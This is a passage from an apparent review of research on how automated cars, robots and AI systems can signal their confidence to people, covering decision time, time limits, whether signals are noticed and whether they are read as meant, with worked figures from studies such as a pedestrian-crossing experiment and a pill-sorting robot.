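An uncertainty display gives people more to read, and several experiments have found that it slows their decisions. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, asked 131 online participants to accept or reject wines with the help of an AI system that explained how each chemical measurement affected its score. When the explanation also showed how uncertain each effect was, people took 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3, and they did not decide correctly more often. The delay disappeared when the system first reduced the influence of unreliable measurements, which left less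 uncertainty to show.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants took longer and agreed with the AI less often when it displayed low confidence. High confidence had no significant effect on either measure. The delay may be useful, since low confidence is a reason to look more carefully.

Other studies have found no delay. In *UncertaintyVis* (2026), participants read text at about the same speed with or without charts of the uncertainty it expressed, and reported no greater time demand with the charts. Korporaal and colleagues list several earlier map studies in which uncertainty displays did not change decision time, and one in which they shortened it.

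The delays seem most likely when a display is complicated or the uncertainty is high. The three-second figure should not be applied directly to the crossing, where it would take up almost half of the 6.5 seconds, because a breakdown of uncertainty across several chemical measurements takes much more reading than "20%". The wine explanations added about a fifth to the decision time, which would be only 0.4 seconds on a two-second reading. A more relevant concern is that low confidence might make a pedestrian hesitate longer than high confidence would, which Luo and colleagues did not measure.

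### Whether results without a clock carry over

An uncertainty signal may pass a test without a time limit and fail one with a limit, because people with plenty of time can make up for a poor signal by studying it longer. Under a limit, they may miss the signal, misread it or rely on something easier. Some signals also take longer to read than others, so a limit may change which one works best.

The colour-map experiments provide the best recent evidence from lay users that extra time can hide a poor design. Kim and colleagues showed participants a map shaded from light to dark blue and asked which side had the greater values. The legend assigned greater values to darker colours on half of the maps, as most people expect, and to lighter colours on the other half. Participants with no time limit and no second task answered more slowly when the legend went against expectation, but they did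 not make significantly more errors.

In a second experiment, the map disappeared after 1.75 seconds, and the unexpected legend now led to clearly more errors. The regression results imply that a typical participant with no second task answered about 86% of these timed questions correctly, compared with about 98% in the untimed experiment. For people who were also monitoring messages, the figures were about 67% with the time limit and 97% without it. These comparisons are approximate because different people took part in the two experiments and the researchers excluded low scorers from the untimed one.

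Some people under the time limit gave no answer, and this was much more common among those with a second task. In that group, when the label "greater" was at the top of the legend, as people expect, the odds of missing the deadline were about a third lower if darker colours also meant more.

Kim and colleagues explained their results with a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one reaches a threshold. If neither reaches it before the deadline, the person gives no answer. According to the model, a second task makes the evidence for the right answer harder to distinguish from the evidence for the wrong one. A confusing design that slows people's answers when there is no deadline may then cause them to miss a deadline when there is one.

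The landing-site experiment is the main evidence on the other side. People without a time limit spent several more seconds on the uncertainty markings but were no more accurate, and people with a limit acted on the markings just as strongly. Extra reading time therefore does not always help. Still, the 25-second limit is generous compared with the time people have at a road crossing, and some participants ran out of time.

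Some evidence suggests that a time limit can also change which design works best. In the main puzzle experiment, the order of AI advice and human judgement affected over-reliance only when there was a timer. Korporaal and colleagues also describe a study of forest-fire maps by Cheong and colleagues (2016), in which people under time pressure judged more accurately when uncertainty was shown with different colours than with text, borders or transparency. These findings don't show that a percentage would lose its advantage over uneven braking. A shorter limit might even increase that advantage, because the motion takes longer to unfold.

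None of these experiments varied the time limit while lay users read an AI system's confidence level. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) comes close. Participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images, or 10 seconds per image, and saw the AI's confidence for each one. Everyone had the same limit because the researchers were comparing ways of paying people. Participants also completed a tutorial that introduced the confidence levels. A direct test would randomly assign untrained people to read the same signal with or without a limit, ask how rushed they felt and count missed answers as failures.

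The crossing experiment falls between a timed and an untimed test. Participants had limited time to use the signal before the approaching car stopped, but they lost nothing by reading slowly, because they could wait for the car to stop and give their ratings later. A participant who first noticed the percentage in the last second of braking could still have rated its visibility highly.

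## Visibility: is the signal noticed?

Visibility, meaning whether a person notices a signal in time, covers four things. A signal is detectable if the eye can pick it up. It is legible if a person can make out its content from where they are standing. It is salient if it draws the attention of someone who is looking at or thinking about something else. It is recognisable if the person can tell that it is a signal and doesn't dismiss it as background.

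### Four ways to miss a signal

Changes in speed can be hard to detect. One participant told Luo and colleagues that it is difficult to notice at night whether a vehicle is slowing down or speeding up. A pedestrian facing an oncoming car sees little sideways movement and has to judge its speed mostly from how quickly the headlights grow and spread apart. The car's movement cannot convey uncertainty to a pedestrian who does not notice the change in speed, however well it imitates hesitation.

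A screen can be easy to detect but hard to read. On a standard eye chart, the letters that mark normal vision span five arcminutes, or a twelfth of a degree. At 35 metres, where the car began to brake, a letter of that apparent size is about 5 centimetres tall:

35 m × tan(5/60°) ≈ 0.05 m

This is the limit for normal eyesight in good conditions, so text that people have to read quickly should be larger. Text on a flat screen also looks narrower from the side, because its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle. For a pedestrian standing 3 metres to one side of the screen's path, the text loses less than 1% of its apparent width at 35 metres, 4% at 10 metres, 29% at 3 metres and 68% at 1 metre. The participants who found the screen harder to read as the car drew closer were probably describing these last few metres, when the car had almost stopped. Letter size therefore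 matters more than viewing angle for pedestrians who need to decide early.

People can miss even a large, bright signal. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, describe two reasons why people miss things in plain view. Inattentional blindness means failing to see something because attention is elsewhere, as when a pedestrian is absorbed in a phone. Change blindness means failing to see a change that happens during a blink or an eye movement. The percentage in the crossing experiment never changed, but a real car's confidence could fall from 90% to 20% while a pedestrian glanced at the other lane.

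The participant who at first thought the display was an advertisement had clearly detected it, and may have read it, but did not recognise it as a signal. People learn to ignore advertisements on buses and taxis. Participants who mistook the percentage for the battery level had a problem with clarity instead, because they knew that the car was displaying information about itself.

### How researchers measure noticing

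The simplest method is to ask people afterwards how well they noticed a signal. These ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on memory and give little information about when people noticed the signal. Asking can also alert people that there was something to notice.

Researchers can measure detection directly by asking people to press a button when they see the signal. This gives a detection rate (the share of signals people catch) and a detection time. However, people who have been told to watch for a signal are more likely to catch it than people trying to cross the road.

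Eye tracking avoids that instruction by recording where people look and for how long. It is still an imperfect measure of noticing, because people can look at something without taking it in, and can notice a light at the edge of their vision without looking at it.

In a recall test, participants answer an open question after the encounter, such as "What, if anything, did you see on the car?" The question doesn't give the answer away, but the test works only once per person, because afterwards they know what to look for. It also misses signals that people noticed, used and then forgot.

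Researchers need trials with no signal whichever method they choose, because some people will say they noticed a signal almost every time. Suppose two pedestrians each watch 100 cars that brake unevenly to signal uncertainty and 100 that brake normally. After each car, they say whether they noticed anything special about the braking.

| | "Yes" after uneven braking (hits) | "Yes" after normal braking (false alarms) | Sensitivity (d′) |
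|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 |
| Pedestrian B | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.32 |

An experiment with only the uneven cars would give both pedestrians a score of 80%. The normal cars reveal that A can usually tell the difference and B mostly cannot. The measure in the last column, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), captures this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The result is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for A and 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32 for B. A person who could not tell the two kinds of braking apart at all would score 0.

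False alarms are a bigger problem for motion signals than for text signals. Few people would report a message on a blank screen, but many might find something special about ordinary braking if a researcher asked them to think about it.

### The visibility question in the crossing experiment

In the study by Luo and colleagues, every car that participants rated gave an uncertainty signal, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the ratings. The only car without a signal appeared in the practice session, before the questionnaires began.

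The two versions of the visibility question, one about information on the vehicle and the other about "anything special" in its braking, also set different standards for a high score. The wording of the display question revealed that there had been information and where it was, and participants only had to have seen the text to justify a high score. For the motion question, they had to see the braking and also judge it unusual. Someone who saw the car slow down, speed up and stop, which was the entire signal, but thought this was normal driving could truthfully answer "not at all".

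A participant could have seen "Pedestrian Detected" very clearly, overlooked the confidence level beside it, and still given the display a high score.

The ratings therefore cannot show whether the display's large advantage in visibility comes from the signals, the questions or both. Bright text is plausibly easier to notice at night than uneven braking, as some participants said in the interviews, but the size of the advantage is a poor measure of how much easier it is.

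Another result casts doubt on the motion question. The low-confidence car braked much more roughly than the high-confidence one, so it should have scored higher if the question measured how noticeable the movement was. But confidence level had no significant effect on visibility and did not interact significantly with the type of signal. Either participants could barely see the difference in the dark, the question was too vague to capture it, or 26 people were too few to reveal it.

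Participants answered the visibility question after the first crossing and could guess that it would come up again, so they had a reason to study the next three cars more closely than a pedestrian normally would. Only the first crossing tested whether people notice a signal they are not expecting, and just six or seven participants started with each of the four conditions.

A fairer comparison would use the same question throughout. Luo and colleagues included one such item, on whether participants could clearly perceive the vehicle's signals, but counted it towards perceived safety. An even better test would start with an open recall question after the first crossing and include cars that brake smoothly and show no message.

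### Drivers who have to look down

Researchers have studied noticing in more detail in cars. Some automated cars need a person ready to take over, who may be reading or watching a video when the car's uncertainty rises. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, pointed out that existing uncertainty displays required drivers to glance regularly at the instrument cluster, the panel behind the steering wheel. Drivers could miss a change between glances.

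One alternative is augmented reality, which places the signal over the driver's view of the road. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), 46 people viewed pictures of a road with overlays showing the car's uncertainty about either its steering or its braking and acceleration. The researchers varied the overlays in 11 ways, including colour, size, transparency and flashing speed. For each variation, participants ranked three versions by urgency and then rated the variation's suitability.

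Colour, which ranged from blue to red, came first on both measures. On a scale where 1 means everyone chose the same order, it scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking and acceleration. Its average suitability ratings were 83 and 79 out of 100, compared with 68 and 59 for transparency, which came second. But participants were looking directly at a desktop monitor, with the three versions side by side. The results show which signals people can put in order and which they like, but not which they would notice while driving.

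A light that drivers can see from the corner of an eye can also show uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues put a 50-centimetre strip of LEDs on top of the centre console of a driving simulator. They asked 25 people to keep their eyes on a tablet below it while the strip changed in brightness, colour, size, position, movement or pulse rate. Participants rated pulsing the most interrupting (4.6 on a seven-point scale) and colour the least (2.2). They considered both logical ways to show uncertainty (5.2 and 5.3). A designer could therefore use colour for small changes and save pulsing for urgent ones.

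Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, then compared a finished version of the strip with a number in the instrument cluster. Twenty-four drivers each did two sessions in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph while they did a visual search task on a tablet. In one session, the cluster showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the car became less certain. In the other, the light strip changed colour and width, and the seat vibrated when uncertainty was highest.

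| Measure | Number in the cluster | Light strip and seat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of gaze on the road at the highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Share of gaze on the display itself at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Rating of how well the display handled attention (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The difference in reaction time was statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of 0.85. At 70 mph, a car travels about 160 metres in the extra 5.2 seconds. Drivers looked less at the light strip because they could notice it without looking, so time spent looking at a signal is a poor measure of its visibility. One driver said they checked the number more often because they weren't confident of noticing a change.

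Twenty of the 24 drivers preferred the strip and seat. They also found the search task and monitoring less mentally demanding with this system, but they did not complete significantly more of the search task.

The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the light. The strip was closer to the tablet than the number was, it used colour where the cluster used digits, and it was paired with a vibrating seat. Kunze also explained both displays beforehand. The results therefore concern how quickly people notice a change in a signal they already know. A pedestrian's task is harder, because a pedestrian has no vibrating seat and may be looking away from the car.

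### A stuck robot on a university campus

Researchers have to leave the laboratory to find out whether untrained people notice an unexpected signal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, placed a robot at three busy spots on a university campus for a total of 15.5 hours. Hidden researchers controlled the robot, which was about 60 centimetres high and looked like a delivery robot. It stopped in front of a puddle full of leaves as if unsure whether it could go on. A pair of lenses on top then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

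Most people walked past without noticing the robot, though it was the only mobile robot operating in the area. The published foot-traffic figures imply that roughly 13,000 people passed during the study, and Yu and colleagues recorded only 29 cases in which an individual or a group helped. These cases understate how many people noticed the robot, because many noticed it without helping. Most of those who noticed it kept walking and turned their heads to watch.

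The researchers tried to make the robot more noticeable during the study. They first added a flag that waved, rotated and nodded, but it did not attract much more attention. They then added a two-note beep, and more people glanced over, including some who had been absorbed in their phones. Unlike the flag, a beep can reach people who are looking the other way.

More glances did not clearly lead to more help. At the first location, people helped 8 times in 3.5 hours before the researchers added the flag and 6 times in 3 hours afterwards. At the busiest location, they helped 4 times in 2.5 hours with the flag alone and 6 times in 3 hours with the flag and the beep. These numbers are too small to show whether either addition made a difference.

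In interviews with people who stopped, fourteen mentioned curiosity about the lenses or the robot itself. Twelve said the flag or the beep had caught their attention, but nine of them had not understood it as a request for help. Some passers-by came over only after seeing a group gathered around the robot.

The low level of attention does not carry over directly to a road crossing, because a pedestrian at the kerb has a strong reason to watch an approaching car, whereas the people on campus could safely ignore the robot. Yu and colleagues had also deliberately hidden the details of the robot's uncertainty, to invite help without pestering anyone. But their study shows how much attention an experiment can create by putting people in a headset with one car to watch.

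Yu and colleagues noted that most passers-by only glanced at the robot, too briefly to take in a sequence of movements, which helps explain why the flag failed. Uneven braking has the same weakness. Someone who looks up for half a second may see a car slowing down or speeding up, but not the pattern meant to express hesitation.

### When a visible signal distracts

A more noticeable signal can distract pedestrians from the traffic. On a two-lane street, a pedestrian reading a screen on one car may not see another car coming from the opposite direction. Luo and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because their participants dealt with only one car.

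Studies of drivers suggest that the risk is real. In a paper on augmented reality, Kunze and colleagues cite research on head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen. When the information was not tied to objects in the scene, drivers focused on the display instead of the road. They performed worse than with a display lower down in the car, but rated the head-up display more highly. Users could similarly rate an uncertainty signal as highly visible even when it distracts them and worsens their performance.

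Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026) summarises a study of drivers who watched a video while the car drove itself. It concludes that an uncertainty display on its own may reduce drivers' attention to driving and lead them to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the video made drivers switch between the screen and the road, and combining interruptions with the uncertainty display looked promising. Participants rated the designs as equally usable. Because this is a short summary by a company that sells driver-monitoring technology, it gives reason for concern about uncertainty displays but not firm evidence.

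One response is to show the signal only when it could change what a person does. Kunze did this at an expert reviewer's suggestion, leaving the light strip dark when uncertainty was very low. But drivers looked at the strip most at the next level up, when it first lit, and Kunze thought it might have briefly distracted them from their task.

Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, applied a similar rule to a vibrating belt, which leaves the eyes free. The belt told drivers which direction another vehicle was approaching from, and the vibration moved back and forth across a wider area when the car was unsure of the exact lane. It stayed still unless a collision was less than nine seconds away at current speeds. After that, its strength increased as the time ran out:

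strength = (9 − seconds to collision) / 9

At six seconds, the belt vibrated at a third of its full range, and at three seconds at two thirds. The 14 drivers in the experiment could understand the signal and used it when they needed it.

This approach is harder to apply to pedestrians. The designer has to decide which confidence levels could change a person's action, and the participants in the crossing experiment disagreed about that. Also, if a signal rarely appears, few people will have seen it before.

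A bigger difficulty is that a missing signal becomes ambiguous. Kunze dealt with this by adding separate lights to show that the strip was working, and could explain them to the drivers in advance. A pedestrian who sees no message cannot know whether the car is confident, the screen is broken or the car has no such display. The car may also have failed to detect the pedestrian, in which case it has no confidence level to report. If cars showed a message only when they were unsure, this most dangerous failure would look the same as confidence. Always showing "Pedestrian Detected" when the car has detected someone avoids the problem for people who know what to expect, because they can treat a missing message as a reason to wait. The display could pulse or change colour only when confidence drops.

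## Clarity: is the signal read as meant?

A signal is clear if the people who read it can correctly tell what the system's confidence is about and how high it is. Suppose a car's screen shows "90%" to indicate how sure the car is that a person is standing at the kerb. A pedestrian who thinks the car is 90% sure it will stop has understood the level of confidence but not what it refers to. Another pedestrian may realise that the car is unsure about stopping but misjudge the level, taking its uneven braking for slight doubt when its confidence is only 20%.

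A signal can be legible or simple without being clear. Some participants in the crossing experiment read the percentage without trouble but took it for the car's battery level. A bare "90%" is simple, but it leaves out what the figure refers to. In focus groups described in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people generally rated short statements as more understandable than complicated ones. But a compact table confused one group. It used plus and minus signs to show which way each source of uncertainty pushed the result, and the group thought the signs cancelled each other out.

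People can also think they have understood a signal when they have not, so asking them whether it was clear is a poor substitute for asking them what it meant.

### A percentage of what?

The percentage in the crossing experiment had no stated subject. Luo and colleagues describe it in one place as the car's confidence in its decision to yield, and in another as its confidence in detecting and predicting the pedestrian's intention to cross. The words beside it, "Pedestrian Detected", suggest that it is about whether anyone is there at all. Each subject gives the low figure a different meaning:

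| What the figure might describe | What "20%" would then mean |
|---|---|
| Whether a person is there | The car may not have recognised the pedestrian |
| Whether the person intends to cross | The car expects the pedestrian to stay on the kerb |
| Whether the car will stop | The car will probably keep going |
| Battery charge | Nothing that matters for crossing |

At 20%, every reading except battery charge gives the pedestrian a reason to wait. Failing to show what the percentage refers to is more dangerous at 90%, because a car can be almost certain that it has detected a person and still not stop.

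"Pedestrian Detected" next to "20%" can also look like a contradiction, since the text reports a detection and the number suggests there probably wasn't one. One participant told Luo and colleagues that the text increased their trust but a figure like 20% made them question what the car was doing.

People also misread weather forecasts, although they have had far more practice with them. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Participants chose the best and worst of three interpretations of the forecast: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it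 as the best, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans preferred "30% of the time" and most often chose the meteorologists' meaning as the worst. A few people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues traced the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases a probability refers to. When a statement leaves it out, people supply one from their own point of view. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem if they took Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

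People who had lived with forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right interpretation (correlation 0.2). Many participants felt they knew what the forecast meant but could not explain it.

The way researchers ask the question affects how much confusion they find. In an earlier study of 79 people in Oregon, which Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, only 3% chose the "time" interpretation and 3% the "area" one. The other options were longer and more carefully worded. Even so, more than half confused the chance of rain somewhere in the area with the chance of rain at a particular point. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, the journalist Sharon Begley describes research in which only about half of 450 students understood such a forecast.

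Misreading the forecast made little difference to whether people would take an umbrella. Those who chose the "days" interpretation would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The stakes were low, and a higher figure is a stronger reason to take an umbrella under all three interpretations. The consequences could be much worse for a pedestrian who mistakes a vehicle's confidence that it has detected them for confidence that it will stop.

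Gigerenzer and colleagues' remedy is to state the reference class. For a car, the full version might be "When this car shows 90%, it stops in 9 out of 10 cases," which is too long for a screen on a moving vehicle. "Stopping: 90% sure" is shorter and at least names the subject, although a pedestrian could still wonder when and where the car will stop. The car would also need a confidence level for stopping, which it cannot get by relabelling its confidence in detecting a person.

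### Which pedestrian?

"Pedestrian Detected" is also ambiguous when several people are waiting. Suppose an adult and a child are standing a few metres apart, and the car has detected only the adult. Both can see the screen, and each could reasonably think the message refers to them. The child would then be relying on a confidence level that applies only to the adult.

A single percentage is also hard to define for a group. Suppose the car is 90% sure about each of three people, and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about all three is

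0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

The screen could show 90% for each person, 73% for the group or, if the figures differed, the lowest individual figure. The last option would be the most cautious, but it might make everyone wait because the car could barely detect one person.

Research on external displays has given little attention to this problem. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, note that most studies involve one pedestrian and one automated vehicle. Their virtual-reality experiment put 40 people in busier traffic as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Some pedestrian scenes included other people standing about 8 metres away, and some included a cyclist crossing the participant's path. A pulsing cyan light band on all four sides of the automated car signalled its intention to yield. In all three roles, participants felt safer and trusted the cars more with the light than without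 it.

This result suggests that one design can work for several kinds of road user, but it does not show that people knew whom the light was for. In the experiment, the car was yielding to the participant, so anyone who assumed the light was meant for them was right. A stricter test would include trials in which the car yields to someone else. The light also conveyed only an intention to yield, and a confidence level about one particular person would be harder to share among road users.

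### What the certainty rating measures

Luo and colleagues assessed clarity by asking people how certain the car had seemed. If a display is clear, people should rate the car as certain when it shows "90%" and as uncertain when it shows "20%". A display that made the car seem certain at both levels would therefore get a high average score while misleading people half the time.

A better measure of clarity is the gap between the ratings at high and low confidence. Suppose the average ratings were 6 and 5 for the display and 4 and 3 for the motion. The display would score two points higher overall, but the gap would be one point for both signals, so people would have distinguished high from low confidence equally well. To find out whether the display was clearer, researchers need to compare the gaps:

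(display at 90% − display at 20%) − (high-confidence motion − low-confidence motion)

This comparison, the interaction between communication approach and confidence level, was not significant. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the percentage communicated the level of confidence better than the braking did. The car did seem more certain at high confidence, so participants picked up some of the information. But the choice between display and motion affected the certainty ratings more than the confidence level did (partial eta squared of .49 against .28). If the signal were clear, the confidence level would have the stronger effect, because the format should not affect how sure the car seems.

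The lack of a significant interaction does not show that the signals were equally clear either. With 26 participants, a comparison like this needs a difference of about 0.57 times its standard deviation across people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If that standard deviation were two points, the display's gap would have to exceed the motion's by about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. The experiment would usually miss a difference half that size.

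Even a wider gap for the display would have been hard to interpret, because the numbers 90 and 20 are far apart, while the researchers chose how different to make the two braking patterns, and both included some hesitation. Rougher braking at low confidence might have widened the gap for motion.

Timing may also have affected the answers, because participants rated the car's certainty after it had stopped and projected a green crossing onto the road. Someone who had just seen the car yield as signalled had good reason to call it certain, whatever percentage had appeared earlier. The question also did not specify what the car was certain about, so participants could interpret it differently and still give the same rating.

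Separate questions would help show whether people read the signal as meant. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a study based on a collaborative puzzle, participants judged how likely a response was to be correct, how confident the AI seemed and what they would do next. Pedestrians could answer similar questions: "How sure was the car?", "What was it sure about?" and "How likely did you think it was to stop?" Someone might correctly report that the car seemed 90% sure and still think it had only an even chance of stopping.

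### A robot that sorts pills

Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested how well people could read signals of a robot's confidence level, then used the signals in an experiment. Sixty online raters watched short videos of a robot arm handling boxes of pills and classified its confidence as low, high or 100%. Each rater saw one of six signals. Three were displays without numbers on a phone attached to the arm: a bar, a gauge and an icon array, which is a grid of 100 small pictures, some of them highlighted. The other three used movement. When the robot's confidence was lower, the arm hovered over the box for longer, carried it more slowly, or did both.

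| Signal | Share of correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Icon array | 0.79 |
| Bar | 0.77 |
| Gauge | 0.71 |
| Hovering and slow carrying | 0.67 |
| Hovering alone | 0.66 |
| Slow carrying alone | 0.51 |

Guessing among three categories would give about 0.33. Only ten people rated each signal, and each person classified nine videos, so the icon array's lead over the bar is two answers out of 90. The results for individual confidence levels are more informative. At 98% confidence, eight out of ten raters classified the icon array correctly, compared with three for the gauge and two for the bar, which probably looked full.

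At low confidence, raters got 29 of 30 classifications right with the combined movement signal, compared with 25 of 30 with the icon array. But they correctly identified 100% confidence from the movement only half the time. Long pauses are easy to spot, but a half-second pause is hard to distinguish from none. The movement therefore showed whether the robot was unsure, but little about finer differences in confidence.

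For the main experiment, Schömbs and colleagues recruited 36 people and told them that a mishap at a factory might have left some pills defective. The robot put one box at a time into a package and signalled its confidence. Participants then decided whether the package was ready to ship or needed more testing. Half saw the icon array and half saw the combined movement signal. At 19% confidence, for example, the arm hovered for almost five seconds and took nine seconds to carry the box, compared with half a second and just over five seconds at 92%.

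Unlike the pedestrians in the crossing experiment, these participants received written and spoken instructions and watched a video of the robot at 100% confidence. Even so, it is not entirely clear whether high confidence was meant to favor shipping a box, because the published description refers in one place to confidence that the box was defective and in another to confidence that it was not. The participants' decisions suggest that most took high confidence to mean that the pills were safe.

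Each participant completed three rounds of ten packages. In the low-confidence round, eight packages had confidence levels between 15% and 25%, and two had levels between 90% and 99%. The high-confidence round reversed these proportions. In the third type of round, the robot signalled 100% confidence for every package. The approximate averages in the table are based on these ranges.

| Round | Average confidence signalled | Screen group's estimate | Movement group's estimate |
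|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 35% | 48.3% | 54.4% |
| High | About 80% | 72.8% | 80.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 75.6% | 87.9% |

Both groups put the three rounds in the right order, but the screen group hardly separated the high round from the 100% round. Their average estimate for the 100% round was 75.6%, which is strange because every icon on the screen was lit. One likely reason is that participants were asked for the robot's "average uncertainty", so a person who understood the screen perfectly could have answered 0%. Four or five such answers among 18 people would lower the average from 100% to about 75%. Others may have reported how much confidence they thought the robot deserved. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the icon array was unclear.

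Participants responded to the confidence level when deciding whether to ship or test packages. They shipped an average of 1.9 packages out of ten in the low round, 7.2 in the high round and 8.4 in the 100% round, though the difference between the last two was not significant. Across all rounds, the movement group shipped significantly more packages than the screen group (7.0 out of ten compared with 4.7).

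Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot signalled 100%. In that round, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the screen group. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Six people in the screen group and none in the movement group changed their minds about at least one package.

The participants' comments help explain the screen group's caution. Many had set a threshold, often 90% or 95%, which they could do because they could see a proportion. Several distrusted a robot that was always 100% sure, thinking it was overconfident or faulty. The signal was clear to these people, but they decided not to believe it. A researcher who looked only at their decisions might have wrongly concluded that the screen was confusing. Extra testing also carried no penalty, so it was a reasonable choice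 for anyone with doubts. The movement group described the robot more simply, as either confident or not.

Participants rated their trust in the robot, which stayed high whatever it signalled, and how well they understood the way it worked. The two groups gave almost identical ratings for understanding, but people felt they understood the robot better when its confidence was high than when it was low. A signal could therefore score well for understandability partly because it reports high confidence.

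### Comprehension tests for symbols

Safety engineers test clarity more directly, with comprehension tests. People who have not been taught a symbol see it in a realistic context and explain in their own words what it means. Judges then sort the answers into categories. The most serious errors are critical confusions, in which someone takes a symbol to mean the opposite of its message, such as mistaking "no exit" for "exit", or reads it in a way that could cause harm.

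The international standard ISO 9186 sets out methods for testing symbols, and the American standard ANSI Z535.3 covers safety symbols. The pass mark usually quoted for the American standard is 85% correct answers with no more than 5% critical confusions, while the one often quoted for international safety symbols is about two-thirds correct. These marks are only a rough guide because requirements can change between editions.

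The interviews in the crossing experiment illustrate how such a test works. If the seven "confidence" readings of the percentage and the six "detection accuracy" readings all count as plausible, that makes 13 out of 26, or 50%. With so few people, the share in a larger population is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 68%. The top of this range is just above two-thirds and well below 85%.

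Four participants, or 15%, thought the figure was the battery level, with an interval from about 6% to 34%, all of it above 5%. It is debatable whether this mistake counts as a critical confusion. A pedestrian who takes "20%" for a low battery misses a warning and may step out because the words say "Pedestrian Detected". The same mistake is less dangerous when the figure is 90%.

These figures do not show that the display would fail a formal test. In an open conversation, one person may mention more than one interpretation, so the 13 plausible readings may have come from fewer than 13 people. Other participants may have understood the display without saying so. The interviews also took place after all four crossings, which gave people time to compare the signals and work out what they were for. A formal test would ask everyone the same question after their first encounter, with the correct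 answers defined in advance.

An early study of displays on cars, *To Walk or Not to Walk*, came closer to a formal test. Fridman, Mehler and colleagues (2017) showed 200 people online a picture of an approaching car with 30 different animated displays and asked, for each display, whether it was safe to cross ("Yes", "No" or "Not sure"). Of the 20 displays meant to indicate that it was safe, only six got the intended answer from at least 80% of participants. For eight, more than half were unsure or took the display to mean "don't walk". Two displays meant to stop people from crossing did better on the whole, but not everyone gave the intended answer.

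Fridman and colleagues argued that a safety-critical message must be interpreted correctly close to 100% of the time. They thought their results might be close to a best case, because participants were paying attention and had nothing else to do. There was also no time limit, since the animations kept playing until participants answered. Participants judged only whether it was safe to cross, so a display could pass the test and still leave people with the wrong idea of the car's uncertainty.

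### Confidence in written AI answers

A chatbot can say in a sentence what its confidence refers to, but this does not always make clear whether the doubt concerns the whole answer, one word or the connection between two facts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays attached to the whole output, to individual tokens (words or parts of words) and to relations. People were more confident in their own answers than in the AI's under every condition, but the size of the difference depended on what the uncertainty was attached to.

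Phrases also leave the level of confidence unclear. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to interpret a word such as "likely" consistently, but interpretations differ a lot between people, and context can change the meaning further. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, members of the public gave "likely" values from below 10% to 100%. Expertise did not remove the problem. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to them.

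People interpret some probability phrases more consistently than others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people agreed enough on the meanings of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to support a standard scale. Designers who express uncertainty in words could therefore use a short fixed list of phrases instead of letting the system generate its own wording.

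Translation adds another difficulty. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read AI answers and give the lowest and highest confidence the AI might have. Individual ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the least certain answers than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers attributed less to the most certain ones. The researchers excluded six of the 70 participants for answers that conflicted sharply with the intended meaning, such as an upper limit above 60% for a low-certainty phrase. Some may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the phrases, so the results could understate the disagreement.

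Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but they may be less accurate. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that language models' written percentages were less well calibrated than the phrases they used to express uncertainty. The models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than either. A reader may therefore understand a written "90%" correctly and still get a less accurate idea of the model's reliability than "probably" would have given.

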